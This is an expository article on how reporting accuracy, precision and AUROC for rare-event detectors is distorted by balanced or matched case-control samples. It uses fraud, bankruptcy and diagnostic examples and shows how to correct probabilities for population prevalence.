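# Reporting accuracy for detectors trained on matched case-control samples of rare events

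## Detectors, rare events and case-control samples

A detector of rare events examines items one by one and picks out those in which an uncommon event has probably occurred. Auditors use such detectors to find companies that have misstated their accounts, banks to find fraudulent card payments, lenders to find firms about to fail, and AI developers to find conversations in which a model behaved unsafely. The people who build these detectors often train and test them on samples in which they have deliberately made the event common, but other people then use them on populations in which it is very rare. A detector that sorted 95% of the sample correctly can be far less useful in the population, for several reasons. Distinguishing these reasons requires some vocabulary, which varies between fields.

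Most detectors output a score rather than a yes or no. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) calls it a suspicion score, which rises as an item looks more unusual or more like past frauds. The score doesn't prove fraud, but investigators use it to decide where to look first, since looking at everything costs too much. To get a yes or no, someone picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it.

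An item in which the event occurred is a case, and any other item is a control. A report should state what counts as one item (the unit of analysis), because the counts depend on it. In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) built a model of accounting misstatements by US companies and named its output the F-score. They found 451 firms with at least one misstated annual report but 837 misstated firm-years, because a firm that misstates its accounts three years running counts as three cases when the unit is the firm-year.

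### Four counts

In an invented population of 1,000 firm-years, 20 contain a misstatement, and a detector flags 114 of the 1,000. Sorting the firm-years by whether they contain a misstatement and whether the detector flagged them gives four counts, and nearly every measure of a detector is calculated from these counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
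| Controls | 98 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, π, is the share of the population that are cases, in the population where the detector is used. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. It is called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning. The miss rate is the share of cases that the detector doesn't flag, 4 of 20, or 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of controls that the detector flags, 98 of 980, or 10%. Medical papers tend to give its complement, the specificity, which is 90% here.

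All of these rates except the prevalence use one row of the table at a time. Precision, the share of flagged items that are cases, uses a column instead. Here it is 16 of 114, or about 14%. So this detector catches four misstatements in five, but about six of every seven firm-years it flags contain no misstatement. A reader who confuses these two rates, which apply at the same threshold, will badly misjudge what the detector can do. Beneish (1999) reports in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* that his model identifies about half of the companies involved in manipulation before public discovery. That figure is a TPR, so it doesn't measure how many honest companies the model also flags.

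Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. For the detector in the table, it is (16 + 882) / 1,000, or 89.8%. A detector that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 98%, because it gets all 980 controls right and only the 20 cases wrong. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the two rows equal weight. It is the mean of the TPR and one minus the FPR, which is 85% for the detector in the table and 50% for the one that never flags.

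Every measure so far except the prevalence depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The TPR and FPR at a given threshold together define the detector's operating point. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies. The area under this curve, the AUROC, does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn case scores higher than a randomly drawn control.

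The invented population has 20 × 980 = 19,600 possible pairs of one case and one control, and the four counts determine the order of some of them. Each of the 16 flagged cases scores higher than each of the 882 unflagged controls, so 14,112 pairs are in the right order. Each of the 4 missed cases scores lower than each of the 98 flagged controls, so 392 pairs are in the wrong order. In the other 5,096 pairs, the case and the control are on the same side of the threshold, so the counts don't determine their order. The AUROC must therefore be between 0.72 and 0.98, and narrowing that range requires the full list of scores. If the case scores higher in 17,640 pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. Detectors with quite different operating points can have the same AUROC.

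### Type I and Type II errors

Many studies of fraud and bankruptcy report errors as Type I and Type II, which can be confusing because the meaning of these terms depends on the null hypothesis. In hypothesis testing, a Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. From here on, the null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong with the firm, so a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a miss, even where a source uses the terms differently. In the invented example, the Type I error rate is 10% and the Type II error rate is 20%.

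Dechow and colleagues follow the same convention. AnalystPrep's *Examination of the Quality of a Company’s Financial Reports*, which teaches Beneish's M-score to finance exam candidates, reverses it, defining a Type I error as passing a manipulator as clean and a Type II error as accusing an honest company. Someone who moves from the M-score to Dechow's F-score, which does much the same job, can therefore find the meanings of the two labels swapped.

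Bankruptcy research has the same problem. In *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, Altman (2000) restates his 1968 study of the Z-score, a weighted sum of five financial ratios in which a low total signals distress. Using accounts from one year before bankruptcy, the model misclassified 2 of 33 bankrupt firms (6%) and 1 of 33 healthy firms (3%). Altman lists these as Type I and Type II errors respectively, apparently because the bankrupt firms are his Group 1.

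With errors that small, the mix-up does little harm. It does more in Altman's second test, which used accounts from two years before bankruptcy. The model missed 28% of the bankrupt firms (9 of 32), which Altman calls the Type I error, and wrongly flagged 6% of the healthy ones (2 of 33), which he calls the Type II error. A reader who assumed the textbook convention would swap the two and conclude that the model catches 94% of coming failures but wrongly flags more than a quarter of healthy firms. With any such paper, it is safer to ignore the labels and find the counts, or at least the author's definitions.

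### Four ways to draw a sample

The simplest design is a random sample of the population, in which every item has the same chance of selection and the share of cases is close to π. Where records are complete, a researcher can use the whole population instead. Dechow and colleagues did this with Compustat, a database of company accounts. They compared misstating firm-years with all others from 1979 to 2002 that had the necessary data, excluding banks and insurers. Their basic model uses 494 cases and 132,967 controls.

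In a case-control sample, the researcher draws cases and controls separately and chooses how many of each to include. From the invented population, the researcher might take all 20 cases and a random 20 of the 980 controls. The sampling fraction, the share of each group that enters the sample, is then 100% for cases and about 2% for controls. This sample is unmatched because every control was equally likely to be chosen.

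In a matched case-control sample, the researcher chooses controls that resemble the cases. Altman started with 33 manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965. He paired them with 33 manufacturers that were still in business, stratified by industry and size, with assets between $1 million and $25 million, and used data from the same years for both groups. The 33 survivors were meant to represent companies much like the ones that failed, not American companies at large.

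The nested case-control sample comes mainly from epidemiology, where the researcher defines and counts a population and identifies the cases in it before drawing the sample. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, worked from 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Ultrasound, the reference test, found a thrombosis in 289 of them. The researchers kept all 289 cases and drew controls at random from the other 1,006 patients, using between one and four controls per case. With one control per case, the sampling fraction for controls was 289 in 1,006, or 0.287.

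That known fraction distinguishes the nested design from an ordinary case-control study. In the ordinary medical studies that Biesheuvel and colleagues describe, researchers select patients from routine hospital records by their final diagnosis. Nobody recorded how many patients came in with the same suspected disease, so the sampling fraction is unknown. The terminology is also unsettled. Biesheuvel and colleagues discuss a proposal by Rutjes and colleagues, who preferred "two-gate design with representative sampling" for diagnostic studies, to avoid confusion with research into the causes of disease. "Nested" describes only where the items came from, so a nested sample can be matched or unmatched.

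Building a matched case-control sample involves two decisions with different consequences: balancing, which sets the share of cases, and matching, which determines which controls are included. Altman did both, using a sample that was half bankrupt firms and choosing every control for its similarity to one of them. Biesheuvel and colleagues balanced their one-to-one samples but did not match them. Beneish matched without balancing. According to Dechow and colleagues, he compared a few dozen manipulators with 2,332 other companies from the same industries and years, so cases remained a small minority. Dechow and colleagues did neither in their own work. If a detector does worse in use than in its test, the first thing to check is whether its makers balanced, matched or did both.

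It also matters whether a sample is used for training or for testing. The model learns its weights from the training sample, and filling that sample with cases gives it more examples of the rare event to learn from. Researchers count errors on the test sample, so its makeup affects the published figures. The two samples need not be drawn in the same way, so a detector trained on equal numbers of cases and controls can still be tested on a random sample. Altman first tested his formula on the same 66 firms from which he had derived it. He classified 63 correctly and warned of an obvious upward bias. That bias comes from reusing the firms and would also arise with a random sample. He then tested the formula on new firms, but again as two separate groups, one bankrupt and one not.

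### Why researchers sample this way

Researchers use case-control samples mainly because cases are scarce. In the data of Dechow and colleagues, misstatements make up 0.37% of firm-years. At that rate, a random sample of 66 firm-years, the size of Altman's, would contain no cases almost four times in five, and it would take about 8,900 firm-years to expect 33 cases. Bankruptcy is about as rare among listed companies. In a master's thesis of the 2025–26 academic year, Oberhößel counted 377 bankrupt firms in 104,367 firm-years of US public companies between 1998 and 2022. Card fraud can be rarer still. Bolton and Hand cite a database in which 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, and only 0.1% once an older detection system had removed the easy ones. As the last figure shows, π describes the items a detector actually receives, which may already have passed through another filter.

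The other reason is cost, which sometimes comes from labeling. To learn which companies had misstated their accounts, Dechow and colleagues read and coded 2,190 enforcement releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in three rounds, and identified 676 firms. Each release was based on an investigation that the Commission had paid for. Labels produced this way are also incomplete, and Bolton and Hand note that a fraud nobody notices enters the data as a legitimate transaction.

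In other settings the labels already exist and running the detector is the expensive part. Biesheuvel and colleagues recommend the nested design for such settings, when the condition is rare, when the test under study is costly or invasive, or when it has to run on stored blood samples or images. All of their patients had undergone the reference test, so sampling the controls would reduce the number of new tests to run but not the number of labels to collect. Altman's situation in the 1960s was somewhat similar, since he took his figures from printed industrial manuals and annual reports and had 22 ratios to consider for every firm he added. With a database such as Compustat, computing a few ratios for a hundred thousand firm-years takes little work, so this argument for small paired samples is now weaker.

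Researchers kept using matched samples after the original reason for doing so had gone. Beaver had compared failed and surviving firms in matched samples shortly before Altman, and Haber (2005), in *Assessing How Bankruptcy Prediction Models Are Evaluated*, describes matched pairs with a two-way classification test as the standard in the field since the mid-1960s. Fraud researchers also adopted matching. Besides Beneish's work, Dechow and colleagues list a study by Ettredge and colleagues of 169 firms matched on size, industry and whether the firm reported a loss, and one by Bayley and Taylor of 129 firms matched on industry, size and period. Haber calls the standard design quite useful academically but "totally useless for any practical application". The second judgment seems too strong, because a paired sample can show that failing firms differ from similar survivors, and on which ratios,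 which is of some use to a practitioner. But it does not directly give the error rates a user would see among unselected firms. For this reason Dechow and colleagues, who wanted a score that anyone could compute for a random firm, decided against matching.

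## How the share of cases in the sample changes accuracy and precision

Of the two decisions behind a matched case-control sample, balancing has the simpler effect, and arithmetic is enough to work it out. Suppose a researcher draws cases at random from all the cases in the population, and controls at random from all the controls. The sample then differs from the population only in its mix. (Matched controls are not a random draw, so matching adds effects of its own.)

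The TPR depends only on cases, and the sampled cases are typical of all cases, so apart from sampling error the TPR is the same in the sample as in the population. The same is true of the FPR and the controls. But precision rises when the sample leaves out most of the controls. In the invented population of 1,000 firm-years, the detector flags 80% of cases and 10% of controls, and its precision is 14%. In a sample of all 20 cases and 20 random controls, it would flag 16 cases and, on average, 2 controls, for a precision of about 89%. The detector is no better than before, but the sample leaves out 48 of every 49 controls and therefore, on average, 96 of the 98 false alarms.

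### The two formulas

A population of N items contains πN cases and (1 − π)N controls. The detector flags TPR × πN of the cases and FPR × (1 − π)N of the controls. Precision is the number of flagged cases divided by the number of flagged items, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

The items that the detector classifies correctly are the flagged cases and the unflagged controls, so

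accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR)

To get the figures for a sample instead, put the sample's share of cases in place of π.

Precision is easier to think about as odds, that is, as the number of true positives for each false positive:

true positives / false positives = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

Here π / (1 − π) is the starting odds, meaning the odds that an item is a case before the detector runs. TPR / FPR, the positive likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a case than a control, and it doesn't depend on the share of cases. In the invented population, the starting odds are 1 to 49 and the likelihood ratio is 8, which gives 8 hits for every 49 false alarms. In the balanced sample, the starting odds are 1 to 1, which gives 8 hits for every false alarm. When cases are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so halving the prevalence roughly doubles the number of false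 alarms per hit.

Accuracy is a weighted average of the TPR and the specificity, with weights π and 1 − π. At a prevalence of 0.4%, the specificity has 99.6% of the weight, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the detector classifies controls. In a balanced sample the weights are equal, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Balancing a sample therefore raises accuracy if the TPR is higher than the specificity and lowers it if the TPR is lower.

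If TPR and specificity are equal, accuracy doesn't change with the share of cases. In an example from *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), both are 60%, so the classifier gets 12 of 20 items right whether the sample has 10 cases and 10 controls or 5 cases and 15 controls. Its precision falls from 0.60 in the first sample to 0.33 in the second. Saito and Rehmsmeier count accuracy among the measures that stay unchanged, which is true of their example but not in general.

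### Which measures move with the mix

Any measure that depends only on the TPR and FPR stays the same when the share of cases changes. These measures include the miss rate, specificity, balanced accuracy and both likelihood ratios (the negative one is the miss rate divided by the specificity). The AUROC also stays the same because it is based on comparing one random case with one random control.

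Measures that combine counts of cases with counts of controls, such as accuracy and precision, change with the share of cases in the sample. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it changes with precision. (It is unrelated to the F-score of Dechow and colleagues.) The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's yes-or-no predictions, also changes. So does the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against TPR as the threshold varies, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across the cases.

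In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated datasets of 10,000 items, keeping the score distributions fixed while changing the ratio of cases to controls from 1:99 to 1:9 to 1:1. The AUROC stayed the same, while the AUPRC, F1 and the Matthews correlation all changed. In one of their examples, the same TPR and FPR gave a precision of 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99.

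### The F-score at two thresholds

The F-score is a convenient real example because Dechow and colleagues published counts for nearly all the firm-years in their database. The score is the model's predicted probability of a misstatement divided by the average probability, so a firm-year with a score of 1.00 is as likely to contain a misstatement as one picked at random. Dechow and colleagues call a score above 1.00 "above normal risk" and one above 2.45 "high risk".

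Their Model 1, which uses only figures from the financial statements, gives a score above 1.00 to 339 of the 494 misstating firm-years and 48,282 of the 132,967 others. At the higher threshold, it flags 93 of the cases and 6,665 of the controls. The population columns in the table below follow from these counts. Dechow and colleagues did not draw a 1:1 sample. The columns for one are calculated, and show the results that equal numbers of cases and controls would give, on average, at the same TPR and FPR.

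| | Above 1.00, population | Above 1.00, 1:1 sample | Above 2.45, population | Above 2.45, 1:1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 68.6% | 68.6% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| FPR | 36.3% | 36.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 66.2% | 94.7% | 56.9% |
| Precision | 0.70% | 65.4% | 1.38% | 79.0% |
| False alarms per hit | 142 | 0.53 | 72 | 0.27 |
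| F1 | 0.014 | 0.67 | 0.026 | 0.30 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.041 | 0.32 | 0.038 | 0.21 |

At the threshold of 1.00, accuracy is nearly the same in the population and the balanced sample, so someone who checked only accuracy would miss the harm done by balancing. Precision is more than 90 times higher in the balanced sample, where about two in three flags are correct. In the population, there are 142 false alarms for every hit.

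The F-score still has some value. An auditor picking firm-years at random would go through about 270 to find one misstatement, while an auditor working through the flagged ones would go through 143. But one in 143 is far lower than "65% precision" suggests. To reach 50% precision in the population with the same TPR, the model could raise only 339 false alarms, so its FPR would have to fall from 36% to about 0.25%.

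The share of cases can also change which threshold looks better. The threshold of 1.00 has higher accuracy and F1 in the balanced sample, but the threshold of 2.45 has higher values of both in the population. A researcher who tuned the threshold to maximize either measure on a balanced sample could therefore choose the one that scores worse on that measure in the population. Flagging nobody would be more accurate in the population than using either threshold, at 99.6%.

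All the counts in the table are in-sample, because Dechow and colleagues calculated them on the firm-years they used to fit the model. They also ran a hold-out test of Model 3, which adds off-balance-sheet, nonfinancial and stock-market variables. They fitted it to data from 1979 to 1998 and applied it to data from 1999 to 2002. It flagged 79 of 107 misstating firm-years and 6,778 of 17,676 others, for a precision of 1.15%. When they fitted and tested Model 3 on the whole period, its precision was only 0.74%.

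Almost all of the model's apparent improvement on the hold-out data comes from the higher share of misstatements, which made up 0.60% of firm-years there and 0.40% in the full data. If the share had stayed at 0.40%, the hold-out TPR and FPR would have given a precision of 0.77%. The share changed without any researcher balancing the sample.

### One detector on three pools

Researchers can seldom check the precision formula against a detector in use, because nobody knows which flagged items are false alarms. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used a detector that looked for sudden moves in the price of S&P 500 futures to find the times of economic announcements. They could tell which flagged times were real from the official release calendars.

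The detector's results were compared on three pools of candidate times. The first was the Federal Reserve's calendar of meetings, in which every candidate was a real announcement. The second was the first Friday of each month, a common date for the US jobs report. The third was business days 6 to 16 of each month, as candidates for the release of inflation figures, so most of the candidates in this pool were ordinary days.

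| Pool | Candidates | Prevalence | Flagged | Flagged and real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 1.000 |
| First Fridays | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6–16 | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 0.183 |

The detector's precision depends on the share of cases in the sample. It averaged 0.955 in the tests on the meetings and the Fridays, but was 0.183 on the business days, close to the 0.177 that the formula gave.

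This success is a little less impressive than it sounds because Huang and colleagues used the TPR they had measured in each pool. Their prediction for the business days therefore already drew on the 109 real announcements the detector had found there. The TPR also varied between pools, from 90% for the Federal Reserve meetings to about 68% and 66% for the other two. For the FPR, they used a theoretical value of 0.361, which is how often the detector would flag a price that moves purely at random.

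A stricter test is to predict the precision on business days from the Fridays alone. The Fridays included about 164 real announcements and 36 other dates. The TPR was 68%, and 11 false alarms on the 36 other dates gave an FPR of 31%. With a prevalence of 10.5%, the formula gives a precision of 0.21. An FPR estimated from 36 controls is uncertain, but the prediction is still far closer to 0.183 than to 0.955.

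Huang and colleagues conclude that testing at high prevalence gives almost no evidence about performance at low prevalence. This holds for the Federal Reserve meetings. That pool had no controls, so any detector that flagged anything would have had a precision of 1, and nobody could have estimated its FPR. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues compared two detectors whose thresholds looked equally strict but whose FPRs were 0.361 and 0.0027. Their precisions were 0.053 and 0.882 at a prevalence of 2%, but a pool made up only of cases would not have shown this difference.

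But the conclusion doesn't apply to a balanced case-control sample. Half of the sample is controls, which is plenty for estimating the FPR if the sample is large and the controls are typical. The sample's TPR and FPR are sound, but quoting its precision would be a mistake.

### Precision without prevalence

Precision is also hard to interpret without the prevalence. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) compares nine machine-learning models with logistic regression on Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2022. No machine-learning model had a precision above 0.10, and the study concludes that this significantly limits their practical value.

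The dataset, however, has 6,790 cases in 48,746 firm-years, a prevalence of 13.9%, so picking firm-years at random would give a precision of 0.139. A detector with a precision below 0.10 would have to flag controls at a higher rate than cases, which is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that several of the models had a superior AUROC. Perhaps the models were tested on data with a much lower share of fraud. If that share was 1%, a precision of 0.09 would be quite good, because random selection would give only 0.01. The F-score's precision of 0.70% is far lower than 0.09, but it is nearly twice the prevalence in its own population.

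### Whether the AUROC is safe to report

The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of cases in the sample, so it is certainly safer than accuracy or precision for comparing detectors across samples with different mixes. It may not be a safe figure to publish from a balanced sample, however. The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online guide to detecting card fraud, describes it as the de facto standard in the field, but adds that there is no consensus on which measure to use and that recent research calls the AUROC misleading for rare events.

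AUROC can even help to locate a problem, because it doesn't depend on the share of cases in the sample. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested MiRFinder, a program that searches for microRNA genes, on two datasets. Its AUROC was 0.992 when the controls were shuffled versions of real genes, and 0.772 when they were stretches of a worm's genome that another program had picked out as possible functional RNA. The share of cases can't explain this difference, so the cases or the controls in the second dataset must have been harder to classify.

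The AUROC gives most of its weight to thresholds that an auditor with a limited budget would never use. It equals the average TPR as the FPR runs evenly from 0 to 100%, so four-fifths of the weight goes to FPRs above 20%. In the data of Dechow and colleagues, an FPR of 20% means about 26,600 false alarms, against 494 cases in total. Even a detector that caught every case would have a precision of only 1.8% at that FPR, and less at any higher one.

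The F-score raises 142 false alarms per hit at one of its recommended thresholds and 72 at the other, but a reader would not guess this from its AUROC. Dechow and colleagues sorted the firm-years into five equal groups by score, and 51% of the cases fell in the top group. From their counts for all five groups, the AUROC of Model 1 must lie between 0.61 and 0.81. It would be about 0.71 if cases and controls were evenly mixed within each group, which sounds modest but usable.

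Several recent papers caution against relying on the AUROC alone when precision matters. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUROC for work that must limit the share of false alarms among flagged items, because a small FPR can still produce many false alarms. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) keeps the AUROC for comparing predictions of different complications, but adds average precision because precision can be low among the patients with the highest scores even when the AUROC is high.

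Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform differently at the top of the ranking, which is the part that matters. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two detectors with an AUROC of 0.8. The first placed many cases at the very top of the ranking, and the second mostly kept cases out of the bottom. With 1,000 cases and 10,000 controls, the second detector had raised about 1,600 false alarms by the time it caught half the cases, a precision of about 24%.

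Richardson and colleagues accept the example but recommend measuring the area under only the left-hand part of the ROC curve, up to an FPR of 10%. In their simulations, this partial AUROC distinguished two such detectors and still didn't change with the share of cases in the sample. The idea is good, but 10% is too high a limit for events as rare as accounting misstatements. At the prevalence in the data of Dechow and colleagues, precision at an FPR of 10% can't exceed 3.6%. For at least half the flags to be correct, the FPR can't be higher than π / (1 − π), which is 0.37% in those data. Anyone using a partial AUROC should choose an FPR limit that suits the prevalence, and state that limit.

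### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend replacing the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve whenever controls greatly outnumber cases. Their best evidence comes from the worm genome, where the test data had 111 cases and 13,444 controls. Of the five programs they tested, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its AUPRC was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but its AUPRC was about twice as high, at 0.106. A biologist who can test only the most promising candidates in the laboratory would probably prefer MiRFinder, but choosing by AUROC would lead them to RNAmicro.

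This recommendation has become common. For example, *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that the AUPRC is more informative when cases are very rare. Its test data include card transactions, 0.17% of which are fraudulent.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong as a general rule. They start by writing the two areas in a similar form. Set the threshold at the score of each case in turn, note the FPR and the share of all items flagged, and average over the cases:

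AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of items flagged)

The AUPRC differs from the AUROC only in the constant 1 − π and the division by the share of items flagged. That share is tiny at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count for much more in the AUPRC, while all false alarms count equally in the AUROC.

Suppose that in the invented population, with its 20 cases and 980 controls, the highest-scoring item is a control and the next is a case. Swapping the two raises the precision at that case's score from 1/2 to 1, and the AUPRC, averaged over 20 cases, rises by 0.025. Suppose instead that the lowest-scoring case is in 200th place, just behind a control. Swapping these two raises the precision at that case's score from 20/200 to 20/199, and the AUPRC rises by about 0.000025, a thousandth as much. The AUROC rises by 1/19,600 in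 both examples, because each swap puts one more of the 19,600 case-control pairs in the right order.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the AUPRC and the AUROC should depend on what the detector is for, not on how rare the cases are. They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and users will act only on the highest-scoring items, as when chemists choose which molecules to test. They recommend the AUROC when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in early cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the detector.

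McDermott and colleagues also raise an objection about fairness. If cases are common in one group and very rare in another, the swap that raises the AUPRC most will tend to be in the first group. They prove this in the limit where the rare group's prevalence goes to zero, assuming the detector's scores are accurate probabilities for that group. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC favored the 5% group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the other group. On four real datasets, where the groups differed less in prevalence, the effect was weaker and the results were mixed. For fraud, the worry would be that a detector keeps improving in industries where fraud is common but not in the others.

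Their literature survey suggests that many researchers adopted the advice without examining it. They found 424 papers claiming that the AUPRC is better when cases are rare. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly address different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier want to know what a detector's output will look like in a given population, and precision is plainly more useful than the FPR for that purpose. McDermott and colleagues want to know which of two models to prefer. They consider the complaint that the AUROC looks misleadingly high irrelevant, since a comparison needs only the order of the models. That reply doesn't help a buyer who has one detector and wants to know whether to use it.

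McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't settle the choice between the AUROC and the AUPRC, but in practice rarity affects how much of a problem false alarms are. The rarer the cases, the more false alarms come with each hit at a low threshold, and the less likely it is that anyone can follow them up. The paper's advice on cancer screening assumes that a clinic can. At the prevalence of accounting misstatements, most users can't, so the top of the ranking matters most and the AUPRC is closer than the AUROC to what they need.

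The area under the precision-recall curve is still a single number averaged over many thresholds. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a competition to detect early cancer in the esophagus, warns that neither this area nor the area under the ROC curve by itself reflects the burden of false alarms. The TPR and precision at a workload users can handle describe that burden directly.

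Another drawback of the AUPRC for case-control samples is that it depends on the share of cases. A detector that scores items at random has an AUPRC equal to that share, so it would get 0.5 on a balanced sample and 0.0037 on the data of Dechow and colleagues. An AUPRC of 0.6 would be only slightly better than chance on the first but far better on the second. Richardson and colleagues tried to remove this effect by subtracting the random detector's value, by dividing by it, and by rescaling the range. None of these adjustments worked, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each detector's precision-recall curve.

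Using the whole ROC curve avoids this problem. Each point on the curve gives a TPR and an FPR, and the precision formula converts that pair into a precision for any chosen π. A balanced sample can therefore yield a precision-recall curve for the population if its cases and controls are typical and the prevalence is known.

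## Recovering population figures from a case-control sample

Many detectors output a probability for each item, such as a 90% chance that a firm-year contains a misstatement. A model trained on a case-rich sample sets these probabilities too high, because it learns how common cases are in the sample as well as what they look like. If the researcher drew the cases and controls at random and π is known, the probabilities can be corrected arithmetically.

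### Correcting a predicted probability

Take a firm-year with a particular set of financial ratios, x. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that it is a case are the starting odds times a likelihood ratio:

population odds = [π / (1 − π)] × [frequency of x among cases / frequency of x among controls]

In a sample where the share of cases is s, the starting odds are s / (1 − s) instead. The likelihood ratio stays the same, as it did for precision, because the cases and controls are random draws. Dividing one equation by the other gives the correction:

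population odds = sample odds × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − s) / s]

Suppose a model trained on a 1:1 sample gives a firm-year a probability of 0.90, and π is 0.4%, roughly the share of misstatements in the data of Dechow and colleagues. The sample odds are 9 to 1, and the last factor is 1 because s is 0.5. The population odds are therefore 9 × 0.004 / 0.996, or 0.036, a probability of about 3.5%. A score of 0.50 corresponds to 0.4%, the same probability as for a firm-year picked at random. A firm-year is more likely than not to be a case only if its score is above 0.996.

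The correction is especially easy for logistic regression. This model multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant (the intercept), and treats the total as the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a fixed number is the same as adding a fixed number to their logarithm, so only the intercept has to change. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call this prior correction. They subtract the following amount from the intercept and leave the other coefficients alone:

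ln { [(1 − π) / π] × [s / (1 − s)] }

For a 1:1 sample and a π of 0.4%, the correction subtracts ln 249, or 5.52, from the intercept. Gruszczyński (2019), in *On Unbalanced Sampling in Bankruptcy Prediction*, applies the correction to a seven-variable model fitted to 40 bankrupt companies and 40 others. If 2% of companies in the population go bankrupt, the intercept falls from 0.79 to −3.10. A company that the original model gave a 60% chance of bankruptcy has a 3% chance after the correction.

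The probit model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, has no such shortcut, but a user can still apply the odds formula to each predicted probability. Skogsvik and Skogsvik (2013), in *On the choice based sample bias in probabilistic bankruptcy prediction*, recommend this to analysts who have a published model but not the data behind it. If the bankruptcy rate rises in a recession, the analyst can change π without refitting the model.

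The correction preserves the order of the items, since a higher sample probability always gives a higher population probability. So it can't improve the AUROC or how well a detector tells cases from controls.

### Weighting the sample

The alternative is to correct the sample before fitting the model. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, proposed weighting each item by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. (Econometricians call a case-control sample a choice-based sample.) A case gets a weight of π / s and a control gets (1 − π) / (1 − s). Each item then counts in proportion to its weight when the coefficients are fitted.

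These weights are inversely proportional to the sampling fractions. In the balanced sample from the invented population, each control represents 49 firm-years and each case represents one. The method also works for a probit, and Beneish fitted one with weights of this kind.

If the model has the right form, both methods approach the right answer as the sample grows, but prior correction is slightly more precise because weighting makes a few controls represent many. With a 1:1 sample and a π of 0.4%, one unusual control gets as much weight as 249 cases.

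The methods differ more when the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of coefficients would make it fit the population exactly. Suppose the log odds of a misstatement rise with a firm's growth and then level off, but the model allows only a straight line. The line that fits best then depends on the mix of items in the sample. Prior correction fits the best line for the balanced sample and then shifts it down, while weighting estimates the best line for the population.

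King and Zeng therefore recommend prior correction to researchers who are confident in the form of their model, and weighting to everyone else. They rely on Xie and Manski's earlier finding that weighting can do better in large samples when the model is misspecified, but don't test this in their own simulations. They did test the standard errors, using simulated datasets of 1,000 items with about 2.8% cases and discarding up to 90% of the controls. The usual standard errors for the weighted model became badly wrong as the number of discarded controls grew, but White's robust standard errors stayed close to the truth, which makes them the better choice for weighted models.

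The advice to prefer weighting seems reasonable for estimating risk across a whole population. It is less clearly right for a detector whose users look only at the highest scores, because the model that fits best overall may not fit best at those scores.

Logistic regression has a separate bias in the opposite direction when cases are few. The mildest case in a small sample is usually more extreme than the mildest case in the population, so the model underestimates how much cases vary and sets the probabilities too low. King and Zeng derive a correction. In simulated data with 20,000 items and 0.15% cases, the largest gap between their estimates and the ordinary ones averaged 1.8 percentage points, which is large for an event that rare.

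### Precision from a nested sample

The same weights recover precision. A researcher who recorded the sampling fractions for cases and controls in a nested sample doesn't need to look up π, because the factor [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − s) / s] equals the fraction for controls divided by the fraction for cases.

Biesheuvel and colleagues checked this with the D-dimer test, a blood test for thrombosis. It was positive in 271 of their 289 cases. In a 1:1 sample, it was also positive in about 178 of the 289 controls. Ignoring the sampling gives a precision of 271 / 449, or 60%. But each sampled control represents 3.48 patients, so the 178 false positives represent about 620, and the precision is 271 / 891, or 30%.

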